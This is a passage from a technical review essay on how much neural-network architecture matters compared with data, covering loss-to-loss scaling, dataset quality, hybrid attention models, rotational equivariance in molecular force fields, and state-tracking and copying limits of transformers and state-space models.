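One group of published transformers did not fit the pattern. They fell on a noticeably different curve from models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues had trained on the same text. Unlike those models, the published ones used weight tying, which means that the same weights turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that weight tying caused the difference but did not test this. If they are right, a fairly minor design choice changed how loss on one dataset translates into loss on another.

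They also cite a 2024 experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, who started with a shallow network and added layers during training. This changed the model's accuracy on other tasks at a given loss, so a training procedure can affect that relationship too.

Much stronger evidence comes from the earlier experiments by Tay and colleagues, who fine-tuned their pretrained models on three sets of language tests. Three of the models had the same pretraining loss but very different test scores.

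| Model | Pretraining loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Large | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Funnel Transformer XL | 1.61 | 79.8 | 68.0 | 83.7 |
| MLP-Mixer XL | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The Funnel Transformer shortens its internal representation of the text from layer to layer. The Mixer is a text version of the image model described earlier. Each has about four times as many parameters as the Transformer Large, so their lower scores cannot be due to a lack of size. The Mixer even scored lower on GLUE than a much smaller Mixer with a worse pretraining loss.

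Many of these tests require a model to compare two pieces of text. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutional models did poorly because they handle such comparisons poorly, and the same may be true of the Mixer. The deficit could have arisen during fine-tuning, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out. Even so, the deficit is hard to reconcile with the idea that architecture affects only how much training a model needs to reach a given loss.

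The two papers are compatible if the popular architectures share the relevant biases. Llama, GPT and Mamba all process text from left to right and combine earlier tokens according to their content. Developers kept these designs partly because they did well on the usual tests. Comparing these models therefore cannot show how much the shared biases matter.

The result is also limited because the tests are well-known sets of English questions, and FineWeb-Edu contains a great deal of text on the subjects that MMLU and ARC cover. The lower losses may therefore reflect familiarity with the subject matter, like CLIP's success with sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' own models were also small, with at most a few hundred million parameters and about 8 billion tokens of training. They think larger models are unlikely to behave differently, but they did not train any.

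### How much better text contributes

Developers have put great effort into choosing and filtering training text, and a few experiments measure the effect. Li and colleagues (2024) compared how efficiently models learn from older and newer text collections in a large study called DataComp-LM (DCLM). According to Gundlach and colleagues, Li's team claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own collection, while most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency.

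In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in text and in models directly. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a program to select useful pages. They trained models with every combination and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. In the largest runs, the newest text reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

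This result differs from that of Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the gain to architecture, because the two papers varied different things. All of Patel and Han's recipes, including the one for 2019, use transformers, so their comparison starts after the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets. Each paper therefore found a large effect for the factor it varied widely. The two roughly agree where they overlap, since Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 2.6 for the smaller refinements.

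Patel and Han also concluded that the gains from text and recipes are mostly independent. Adding a fixed effect for each recipe to one for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. However, the savings in computation overlapped more than this suggests. If they were fully independent, the newest text and recipe together would cut computation by a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Their joint figure of 1.57 per year comes to only about 15 over the six years.

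The choice of test matters here too. Training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because the Pile's patents, legal opinions and computer code are of little use for general questions in English. Patel and Han expect different text to work better for other tests, such as tests of programming.

They also warn that their models were very small and that careful selection may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to spare for poor text. With a large model, strict filtering might also leave so little text that the model must train on the same pages many times. They think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

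Epoch AI's newsletter post also suggests that better data explains most of the recent gains in training efficiency. One argument is that models kept improving during a year when training computation grew little. The post also counts distillation as an improvement in data, citing DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train the teacher. The post leaves open whether better data and the transformer's growing advantage together are enough to explain the measured progress.

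### Do different networks form the same representations?

If different architectures behave alike after training on the same text, they might also work alike internally. A network represents each input as a vector, and inputs it treats as similar usually have vectors close together. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that these representations converge as models become more capable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models approach a shared statistical picture of the world despite differences in architecture, training data and type of input.

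This would support only half of Betker's claim. It implies that architecture matters less as models improve, but also that the choice of dataset matters less, because a model trained on images and one trained on text would end up with similar representations.

Researchers can test the hypothesis by giving an image model a set of photographs and a language model their captions. For each item, they list the ten nearest items in each model and count how many appear on both lists. If seven do, the overlap is 0.7. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the vectors at once.

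*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. One possible reason is that researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

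Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that they no longer matched, recalculating the scores, and checking how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. After this correction, the global convergence largely disappeared. The lists of neighbours still overlapped, even between images and text, but the distances to those neighbours did not agree across models.

The question is still open, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that applying the correction to the best score over all layers can itself make global convergence disappear. Similar representations also do not guarantee similar behaviour. Two networks may both represent an image of a cow on a beach as close to images of other cows, but one may label it "cow" while the other relies on the sand and labels it "camel".

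### Transformers and hybrids

Developers have recently begun to replace some of the transformer's attention layers. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes hybrids of attention and other layers as a mainstream choice for language models. In one such hybrid, Qwen3.5, three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which have a fixed-size memory. For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer partly erases what its memory holds for similar tokens and writes in new information.

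Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) made an unusually large and careful comparison in *Olmo Hybrid*. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, a transformer with about 7 billion parameters, with Gated DeltaNet layers. They kept the model's size and training nearly the same, and trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on ordinary web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer.

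The hybrid matched the transformer's MMLU accuracy while its web-text loss was still higher, so the architecture seems to have slightly shifted the curve relating loss to accuracy. If the new layers had only moved the model along a fixed curve, both savings would have been the same. The evidence is limited, because there was one full-scale run of each design, MMLU accuracy can fluctuate during training, and the researchers also changed a few other settings.

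The hybrid also did worse on some tests. At the end of pretraining, it scored 67.4 on multiple-choice questions in science and technology, against 64.0 for the other model, but 17.1 against 19.6 on programming. After further training on selected text, it was ahead in both, but Merrill and colleagues had by then changed the text mixture and the batch size, so that comparison is less controlled. They also tested the models on RULER, which measures how well a model finds and uses information in long texts. When they adapted both models to long texts with the same method, the hybrid scored 92.8 against 95.8 on texts of about 4,000 tokens and 76.9 against 70.9 on texts of about 64,000.

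In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) compared the same two models' predictions token by token. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability for nouns, verbs and other content words, and 2.4% more for function words such as "the" and "of". It had almost no advantage on phrases that repeated earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person or thing had which property, while the transformer was better at choosing the right closing bracket. Two models with similar average loss may still have different strengths, because the average combines all these cases.

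Some differences between architectures may shrink with more training. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) fitted scaling laws to a transformer and several hybrids and found almost the same lowest possible loss for each. By that estimate, the transformer would need more data but would eventually catch up. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), the ordinary loss curves of hybrids and full transformers were nearly the same. On long texts, the designs differed greatly after little training but much less after more training. However, those models had at most about half a billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo models still differed on long texts after training on trillions of tokens.

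## From 2021: built-in symmetry in models of molecules and physics

Cranmer and others pointed out in reply to Sutton that physics, unlike language, has some rules known to be exact. If a molecule turns in empty space, its energy stays the same and the force on each atom turns with it. Because this rule is exact, molecules offer an unusually clean test of whether data can replace a prior.

### Building rotation in or learning it

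A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. In symbols, *f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*) for every rotation *R*. Suppose the true force on an atom is (2, 0, 0). Rotating the input a quarter turn about the third axis changes the true force to (0, 2, 0). If an equivariant network predicts (1.8, 0, 0) before the turn, it must predict (0, 1.8, 0) afterwards. Its error is 0.2 in both cases, and would be the same size in any other orientation.

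Designers can achieve this by giving the network only the distances and angles between atoms, which rotation does not change. They can also let the network use vectors but restrict it to operations whose results rotate with their inputs, such as adding two vectors or multiplying one by a number.

The alternative is augmentation, in which a program rotates each training example at random, rotates the correct forces by the same amount, and trains an ordinary network on the result. A sphere has about 41,000 square degrees. If directions are spaced 15 degrees apart, each takes up about 225 square degrees, so the top of a molecule can point in about 183 directions. For each direction, the molecule can also spin in 24 steps of 15 degrees, which makes about 4,400 orientations. Covering all of them for 34 million molecules would take about 150 billion examples.

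A network does not need nearly that many. Forces usually change smoothly as a molecule turns, so a network that is accurate at two neighbouring orientations will probably be accurate between them. A single orientation also provides examples of similar bonds at many angles, because a molecule of 44 atoms has at least 43 bonds pointing in various directions.

Without such variety, a plain network can fail. *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) describes two small networks, one plain and one equivariant, trained only on points in a single plane. On randomly rotated points, the plain network failed, while the equivariant one did as well as before. When training included random rotations, the plain network eventually learned the task, but a plain network usually needs more data and time to match an equivariant one this way.

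### AlphaFold and the turn away from symmetry

The best-known move away from built-in symmetry came with DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) introduced AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. This version gave each amino acid its own reference frame, a set of three axes that turns with it, so positions measured from that frame stay the same when the whole protein turns.

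Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented AlphaFold 3 in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The model no longer depends on these frames, as *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* explains. It starts with random atom positions, and a transformer working on the raw coordinates removes the noise step by step, a method called diffusion. According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2*, the part of the program that produces the shape dropped nearly everything that people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) lists AlphaFold 3 among several molecular models that perform strongly with augmentation and no equivariance.

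AlphaFold 3 is good evidence that a model can be excellent without built-in rotational symmetry, but it does not show that removing the symmetry improved the model. The new version also had to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules, which have no amino acids to attach frames to, and no one changed only the treatment of rotation.

Wang, Elhag and colleagues (2023) made a stronger claim in *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, whose title alludes to Sutton's essay. Their diffusion model generates conformers, the shapes a molecule can take as its parts turn around its bonds. It predicts coordinates from the atoms and bonds, with no built-in rule about rotation or bond angles. Torsional Diffusion, the strongest earlier model, takes the local structure around each atom from conventional chemistry software and generates only the angles of rotation around bonds.

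Wang and colleagues trained models on 304,000 drug-like molecules, with 44 atoms on average, and then tested the models on molecules with more than 100 atoms.

| Model | Coverage, drug-like molecules (%) | Error, larger molecules (ångströms) |
|---|---|---|
| Torsional Diffusion | 72.7 | 1.93 |
| New model, 13 million parameters | 79.4 | 2.02 |
| New model, 64 million parameters | 84.0 | 1.71 |
| New model, 242 million parameters | 84.7 | 1.64 |

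Coverage is the share of a molecule's known shapes that at least one generated shape closely matches. The error measures how far atoms are from their places in the best-matching shape. The smallest new model did better than Torsional Diffusion on familiar kinds of molecules but slightly worse on larger, unfamiliar ones. The two bigger versions did better than Torsional Diffusion on both, so a larger network with less built-in structure generalised better to unfamiliar molecules.

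This does not show that symmetry was the problem. Torsional Diffusion failed on 25 molecules because the chemistry software could not work out their local structure, so the errors are for the other 77. The assumption that this software is right is sometimes false, unlike the assumption of rotation symmetry. Wang and colleagues also enlarged only their own model, so Torsional Diffusion might have improved with size too.

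Another experiment, on smaller molecules, changed the orientations of the training shapes. Rotating all the shapes by the same amount made little difference, but giving each shape its own random rotation made the results worse. The original shapes therefore seem to follow a hidden convention about orientation, probably from the simulations that produced them, and the model had relied on it. When each shape got a new random rotation at every pass through the data, coverage fell slightly, and a larger network recovered most of the loss.

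Rotation may also matter less for generating molecular shapes than for other tasks. The input, a list of bonds or a sequence of amino acids, has no orientation, and a correct shape is still correct when rotated. A network that predicts forces, however, receives atoms in a particular orientation and must return forces that match it.

### Scaling laws with and without symmetry

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. The networks had to predict how colliding objects move, given their positions at two moments. A physics simulator supplied 400,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects and 96 time steps. The researchers varied the training computation *C* from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations and fitted a scaling law for the best loss at each budget:

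Standard transformer: L = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

Equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

The exponents agree within the margin of error, so symmetry seems to have changed only the constant. At every budget, the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's. By the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. In practice the advantage was smaller, because the equivariant network ran less efficiently on the hardware. Brehmer and colleagues report that training times could differ by up to a factor of ten for the same number of operations.

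They also fixed the computation at 10^18 operations and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the standard transformer did much worse than the one with built-in symmetry, but randomly rotating the examples over thousands of passes through the data closed the gap. When every example was new, the rotations made no difference, because a rotated copy of a new scene is no more informative than the scene itself.

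Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained four network designs on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once. They started each design at about a million parameters and enlarged it until it filled the 40 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. All four designs pass information between nearby atoms but represent geometry differently.

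| Design | Representation of geometry | Exponent for computation | Computation needed to halve the loss | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Vectors between atoms, no rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 132 times | 0.31 |
| EGNN | Vectors, equivariant | 0.173 | 55 times | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times | 0.50 |
| eSEN | More detailed features, equivariant | 0.403 | 5.6 times | 0.75 |

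The designs also improved at different rates when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training by processor time instead of by number of operations, so slow hardware did not eliminate the difference.

Augmentation did not change the plain network's exponent for computation. In one test, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the network on each molecule together with five rotated copies, which multiplied the computation per molecule by six. In another, they trained it 100 times over on 1% of the molecules. Without rotations, the network eventually overfitted, meaning that it learned details of the training molecules that did not apply to others. With rotations, it improved at the same rate as when it was trained on new molecules, but the gap between it and eSEN kept growing.

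Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should build symmetry in, especially for large models. However, symmetry alone does not explain their results well. EGNN and eSEN are both equivariant, but their exponents are 0.173 and 0.403, while the plain network and EGNN differ by only 0.03. The exponent also rose when the researchers let eSEN use more detailed features without changing its symmetry. Much of the gain may therefore come from describing the arrangement of an atom's neighbours in more detail.

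The small size of the rotation group is another reason for doubt. The training molecules averaged about 27 atoms, or 81 coordinates, and rotation accounts for only three of these. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same comparison in general terms but take it as a sign that symmetry does more than reduce the number of dimensions. Under either interpretation, architecture changed how fast the loss fell with scale, as it did when transformers replaced LSTMs.

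### A transformer without physical structure

The plain network in that comparison may have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh had trouble training standard transformers stably on this task, and the plain design they used instead got worse with more layers. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues did train a standard transformer in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They used the architecture of the language model Llama 2 with few changes and trained it on 4 million structures from the same collection, Open Molecules 2025. The network received each atom's type and coordinates but no list of neighbours, and it had no built-in rule about rotation.

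A transformer with 1 billion parameters achieved accuracy competitive with that of an eSEN with 6 million, using the same data and number of operations. The test molecules had compositions that did not occur in the training data. The transformer trained and ran faster despite its size, because current hardware and software suit its operations better.

The transformer had also learned to rotate its predicted forces almost exactly with the molecule. Kreiman and colleagues rotated each molecule and compared the new predictions with the original ones, rotated by the same amount. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement in direction and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. In the early layers, the attention between two atoms fell roughly with the inverse square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do. It dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, about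 where designers of physics-based networks usually cut off interactions by hand.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn rotation and locality from data, but it does not show whether symmetry changes the exponent. Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one budget, and two designs that perform equally at that budget could still improve at different rates as it grows. They report scaling laws for transformers with up to 1 billion parameters but not for eSEN.

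### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether examples or computation were scarce. Brehmer and colleagues found that augmentation can largely replace built-in symmetry when examples are scarce and computation is plentiful. A plain network with little computation still has to use some of it to learn a rule that an equivariant network has from the start. Augmenting the data with rotated copies does not avoid this, because processing the copies also takes computation.

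Even in small experiments, augmentation does not always make plain networks perform as well as equivariant ones. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) compared plain and equivariant networks with roughly the same number of weights at predicting how the molecules in an image are aligned. Augmentation improved every plain network, but the equivariant ones still did better.

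Engineering effort also matters. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that equivariant networks often need careful tuning, and that developers' time can be a tighter limit than computation. Plain transformers benefit from years of work on software, hardware and training methods. *Zatom-1* (2026) suggests that more work on equivariant designs could be worthwhile. It presents a transformer for molecules and materials that has no built-in rotational symmetry, and an equivariant counterpart that learned faster and scored higher on molecular tasks. The paper argues that AlphaFold 3's success had led many researchers to dismiss equivariant designs too quickly.

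The long-run value of built-in symmetry depends mostly on whether it changes the exponent or only the constant. If it changes only the constant, an equivariant network saves about the same proportion of computation at every scale, and faster hardware for plain transformers could permanently cancel that advantage. If it changes the exponent, the advantage grows with scale and eventually outweighs any fixed difference in speed. With Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the ratio of the plain network's loss to eSEN's by 1.8.

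Brehmer and colleagues isolated the effect of symmetry better, because their two transformers were otherwise similar. Their result suggests that symmetry mainly changes the constant, while the richer descriptions of geometry in eSEN may change the exponent. But the two experiments used different tasks, and no one has yet varied symmetry and geometric detail separately at several scales.

The exponent also depends on the data. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three force fields, including MACE, which has built-in rotational symmetry, and PET, which does not, on 10,000 to 1.16 million structures. The exponents varied with the architecture, the predicted quantity, the method of choosing training structures and the test set. Relative loss was strongly associated with how much the test structures differed chemically from the training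 structures. Built-in rotational symmetry guarantees consistent predictions for a molecule in an unfamiliar orientation, but not accurate predictions for an unfamiliar combination of elements.

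## From 2022: tasks on which the architecture or the random seed decides

In the experiments on molecules and physics, a plain network usually needed more data or computation to match one with built-in symmetry. On some simple tasks with strings of symbols, more data and computation did not help, but a different architecture did. In other cases, networks with the same architecture and training data behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs when only their random seeds differ.

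### Rules that apply at any length

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained networks on 15 tasks with exact rules. In the parity task, for example, the input is a string of *a*s and *b*s, and the network must report whether the number of *b*s is even. The training strings had up to 40 symbols and the test strings had 41 to 500, to test length generalisation, the ability to apply a rule to inputs longer than any in training.

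The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory they require. A machine can solve the parity task with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", by switching between them at each *b*. Reversing a string requires memory that grows with the string, but a stack is enough. The machine puts each symbol on top of the stack as it arrives and then takes them off from the top, so the last symbol comes out first. To write a string out twice, the machine needs the first symbol first, but a stack has that symbol at the bottom. It needs something like a tape, on which it can reach every symbol.

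Delétang and colleagues compared five main designs: a recurrent neural network (RNN), an LSTM, a Stack-RNN, a Tape-RNN and a transformer. An RNN takes in one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size vector. The LSTM is a more elaborate RNN. The Stack-RNN and the Tape-RNN are RNNs with a stack or a tape attached, and they learn when to write to it and read from it. The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols on the longer strings, for the best of ten random seeds.

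| Task | Guessing | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Following steps around a ring of five positions | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing a string twice | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Adding binary numbers | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
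| Sorting a string of five kinds of symbol | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

The RNNs mostly performed as expected given their memory. The transformer did not fit the ranking, because it failed on parity, one of the easiest tasks, but could sort. Sorting a string of five kinds of symbol only requires counting each kind, which LSTMs and transformers can do.

A shortage of data does not explain the failures. The networks received new strings throughout training, about 128 million for a typical network, and most did almost perfectly on strings of the training lengths. More training and larger networks did not remove the limits either. The right data still mattered, though. To learn to reverse long strings, the Stack-RNN needed both its stack and some training strings of at least about ten symbols. When all its training strings were shorter, it seems to have memorised the answers.

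To find out why the transformer failed, Delétang and colleagues examined one trained on the ring task. The order of the steps doesn't matter in this task, so a network only needs to count the steps of each kind. But attention averages over the input, so the transformer calculated the frequency of each kind of step instead of the number. One additional step forward changes that frequency by 5 percentage points in a string of 20 steps, but by only 0.2 in a string of 500, where the network could no longer reliably tell the five answers apart. The researchers also suspect that the transformer's position encodings contributed to the failure, because they take on new values in longer strings.

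These transformers were small, and training may fail to find weights that solve a task even if such weights exist. The scores also depended on how the network produced its output. In the main experiment, the transformer gave its whole answer at once. When it instead produced one symbol at a time and received each as input for the next, its score for writing a string twice rose from 52.8% to 100%, but its score for sorting fell from 91.9% to 40.4%.

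### Why a fixed number of layers limits state tracking

Suppose a model is given a list of swaps among five cups and must work out where each cup ends up. This requires state tracking, or working out the current state of something from a series of changes. An RNN can update its record of the cups once per swap, so it performs more sequential steps on longer lists. A transformer processes all the swaps in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. It could combine neighbouring swaps in the first layer, combine the resulting pairs in the second, and so on. Eight swaps would need three layers, and 1,000 would need ten. Some lists will therefore be too long for this method, however many layers the network has.

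Some tasks have a shortcut, such as the parity task, which a network can solve by counting the *b*s because their order does not matter. With swaps, the order changes the result. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two letters and then the last two gives BCA, but the opposite order gives CAB.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input. Tracking swaps among five objects falls outside this class if a widely held but unproven conjecture in complexity theory is true. Following variables through a computer program is difficult for the same reason, as is following a chess game when each move gives only the starting square and the target square.

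One might expect state-space models such as Mamba to do better, because they process the input in order and carry a summary forward. Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba has the same limit as a transformer. Its layers update the summary *h* with each new token *x*:

*h*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ*h*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

In Mamba, the matrix *A*ᵢ is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the summary by a separate factor and never moves anything between positions. The combined effect of many tokens is a product of these factors, which a computer can calculate in a few parallel steps. This makes training fast but also limits the model to TC⁰.

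Merrill and colleagues then let *A*ᵢ be any matrix and depend on the token. Such a matrix can exchange two entries of the summary, which a swap requires. They tested the models on three tasks that each had 60 possible states but different rules for combining the changes. An RNN and the modified state-space model solved all three with a single layer, at every length tested. On the two tasks in which order matters, transformers, Mamba and S4, an older state-space model, needed more layers as the inputs got longer.

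One of these two tasks can be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, but Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether the networks were unable to represent such a solution or failed to learn it. The experiment therefore shows a practical disadvantage beyond what the theory proves.

For simpler kinds of state tracking, a smaller change is enough. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) shows that a single number can track parity if the model can multiply it by a negative factor that depends on the token. The number starts at 1, and the model multiplies it by −1 at every *b* and by 1 at every *a*, so it is −1 after an odd number of *b*s and 1 after an even number. If the model can use complex numbers, it can count in cycles of any length *k* by rotating the value by one *k*th of a circle at every *b*.

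### Why a fixed memory limits copying

A fixed-size summary causes a different problem when a model has to repeat its input exactly. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten letters, but a 32-bit memory has only about 4.3 billion states, so many strings must lead to the same state. Because the model's output depends only on that state, it can copy at most one string per state, or about 0.003% of all ten-letter strings. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a general version of this limit for every model with a fixed-size memory.

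A transformer avoids the limit because it stores vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the input. It can copy by finding where the last few letters it wrote occur in the original and writing the letter that comes next. The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained seem to have learned this method. They made more mistakes when a sequence of five or more letters occurred twice in the original, which leaves two possible places to copy from.

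The proof alone does not rule out copying texts of ordinary length. Jelassi and colleagues note that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so they also compared trained networks. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, each network was trained on strings of up to 50 letters until it copied them perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more gradually.

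The length of string that a transformer could copy depended on its position encoding. Transformers with RoPE, which rotates the vectors according to their position, did much worse on long strings than transformers with no position encoding. With an encoding that the researchers designed to suit the lookup method, transformers copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly, 20 times the length of the longest training string. Transformers with different position encodings can therefore generalise very differently.

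The difference also appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, both trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer. They gave the models a list of invented names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. When the list had at least 70 entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba generally had a slightly lower loss than a Pythia model of the same size.

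This result limits what the loss-to-loss experiments can show about architecture. Llama and Mamba followed nearly the same curves in those experiments, but average loss on common test questions probably depends very little on finding one detail in a long list. On a standard set of questions about paragraphs of text, Mamba and Pythia did about equally well when the paragraphs were short, but Mamba's results worsened faster as the paragraphs grew longer.

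A change in the input can sometimes make up for the limited memory. In one task, a network received a random string and a short piece of it, and had to output what came after that piece in the string. When the piece followed the string, Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training, because they had to store the whole string in case any part of it was needed. When the piece preceded the string, they only had to detect it and could discard the rest, and they handled longer strings perfectly. Several of the transformers did worse than Mamba on this version.

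### Writing out the intermediate steps

A transformer can overcome the limit on state tracking without a new architecture by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, a method called chain of thought. In the cups example, the model would write down the arrangement after every swap. Each arrangement becomes part of its input, so a few layers are enough to compute the next one from the latest arrangement and a single swap.

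*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that this works if the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can then solve any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including tracking swaps among five objects. Far fewer steps would not be enough, because a transformer remains within TC⁰ if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, according to the results collected in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). For 1,000 swaps, that would be on the order of ten steps.

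These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) acknowledges this limitation and suggests that fine-tuning, for example with reinforcement learning, might help models use the steps well. In practice, developers can include worked solutions in the training data or reward a model for correct final answers. The architecture creates the difficulty, and the training data can provide a way around it, but the model's output becomes much longer.

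### Designs that can learn a task and models that have not

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests newer designs on StateBench, a set of artificial problems in which a model must track the values of several variables. The designs include Gated DeltaNet, the kind of layer that replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo Hybrid. The researchers trained 275-million-parameter models on problems with 8 to 256 updates and tested them on problems with up to 64,000.

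| Type of update | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value that never changes | let x = 4 | Learned, but failed on much longer problems | Worked at all lengths |
| A new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Learned, but failed on much longer problems | Worked at all lengths |
| A change to the old value | x = x + 5 | Failed on longer problems | Worked at all lengths |
| A swap of two variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Learned, but failed on much longer problems |

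How well Gated DeltaNet handled swaps depended on the allowed range of β, a number that controls how strongly each token changes a layer's memory. For each token, the layer multiplies its memory by *I* − β*kk*ᵀ, where *I* leaves the memory unchanged and *k* is a vector of length 1 that the layer calculates from the token. In the usual version, β lies between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 the layer erases whatever it has stored in the direction of *k*. If β can go up to 2, the layer can also reverse the sign of what is stored there. With *k* = (1/√2, −1/√2) and β = 2, the multiplication swaps two numbers, turning a memory of (3, 7) into (7, 3).

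Models with the wider range handled problems involving swaps at up to roughly ten times the training length, while those with the usual range began to fail as soon as problems exceeded the training length. Hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet showed the same difference. Because the two versions otherwise share the same design, this is good evidence that the form of an update can decide how far a learned rule extends.

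Theory predicted only some of these results. Recurrent models without negative factors did well on the parity-related problems in the third row, although an earlier proof had seemed to show that such layers cannot track parity. The proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the StateBench paper shows that rounding in a real computer can make tracking parity possible. An idealised transformer can represent a solution for the first three types of update at any length, but the trained transformers did not learn one that kept working as length increased.

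Models needed both a suitable architecture and suitable training data, as with the Stack-RNN and its longer strings. The paper also tested Olmo 3 and its hybrid version without training them on StateBench, and both did no better than chance on problems with swaps, even short ones. The hybrid has the wider range of β, and smaller hybrids with that range had learned these problems from direct examples. The architecture made the skill learnable, but the general training text apparently did not teach it.

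Wording also mattered. The paper presented the same problems in six formats, including computer code and spreadsheet entries. On the easiest problems, small models were nearly perfect in one format and close to chance in the spreadsheet format. They had not learned a general rule for tracking variables.

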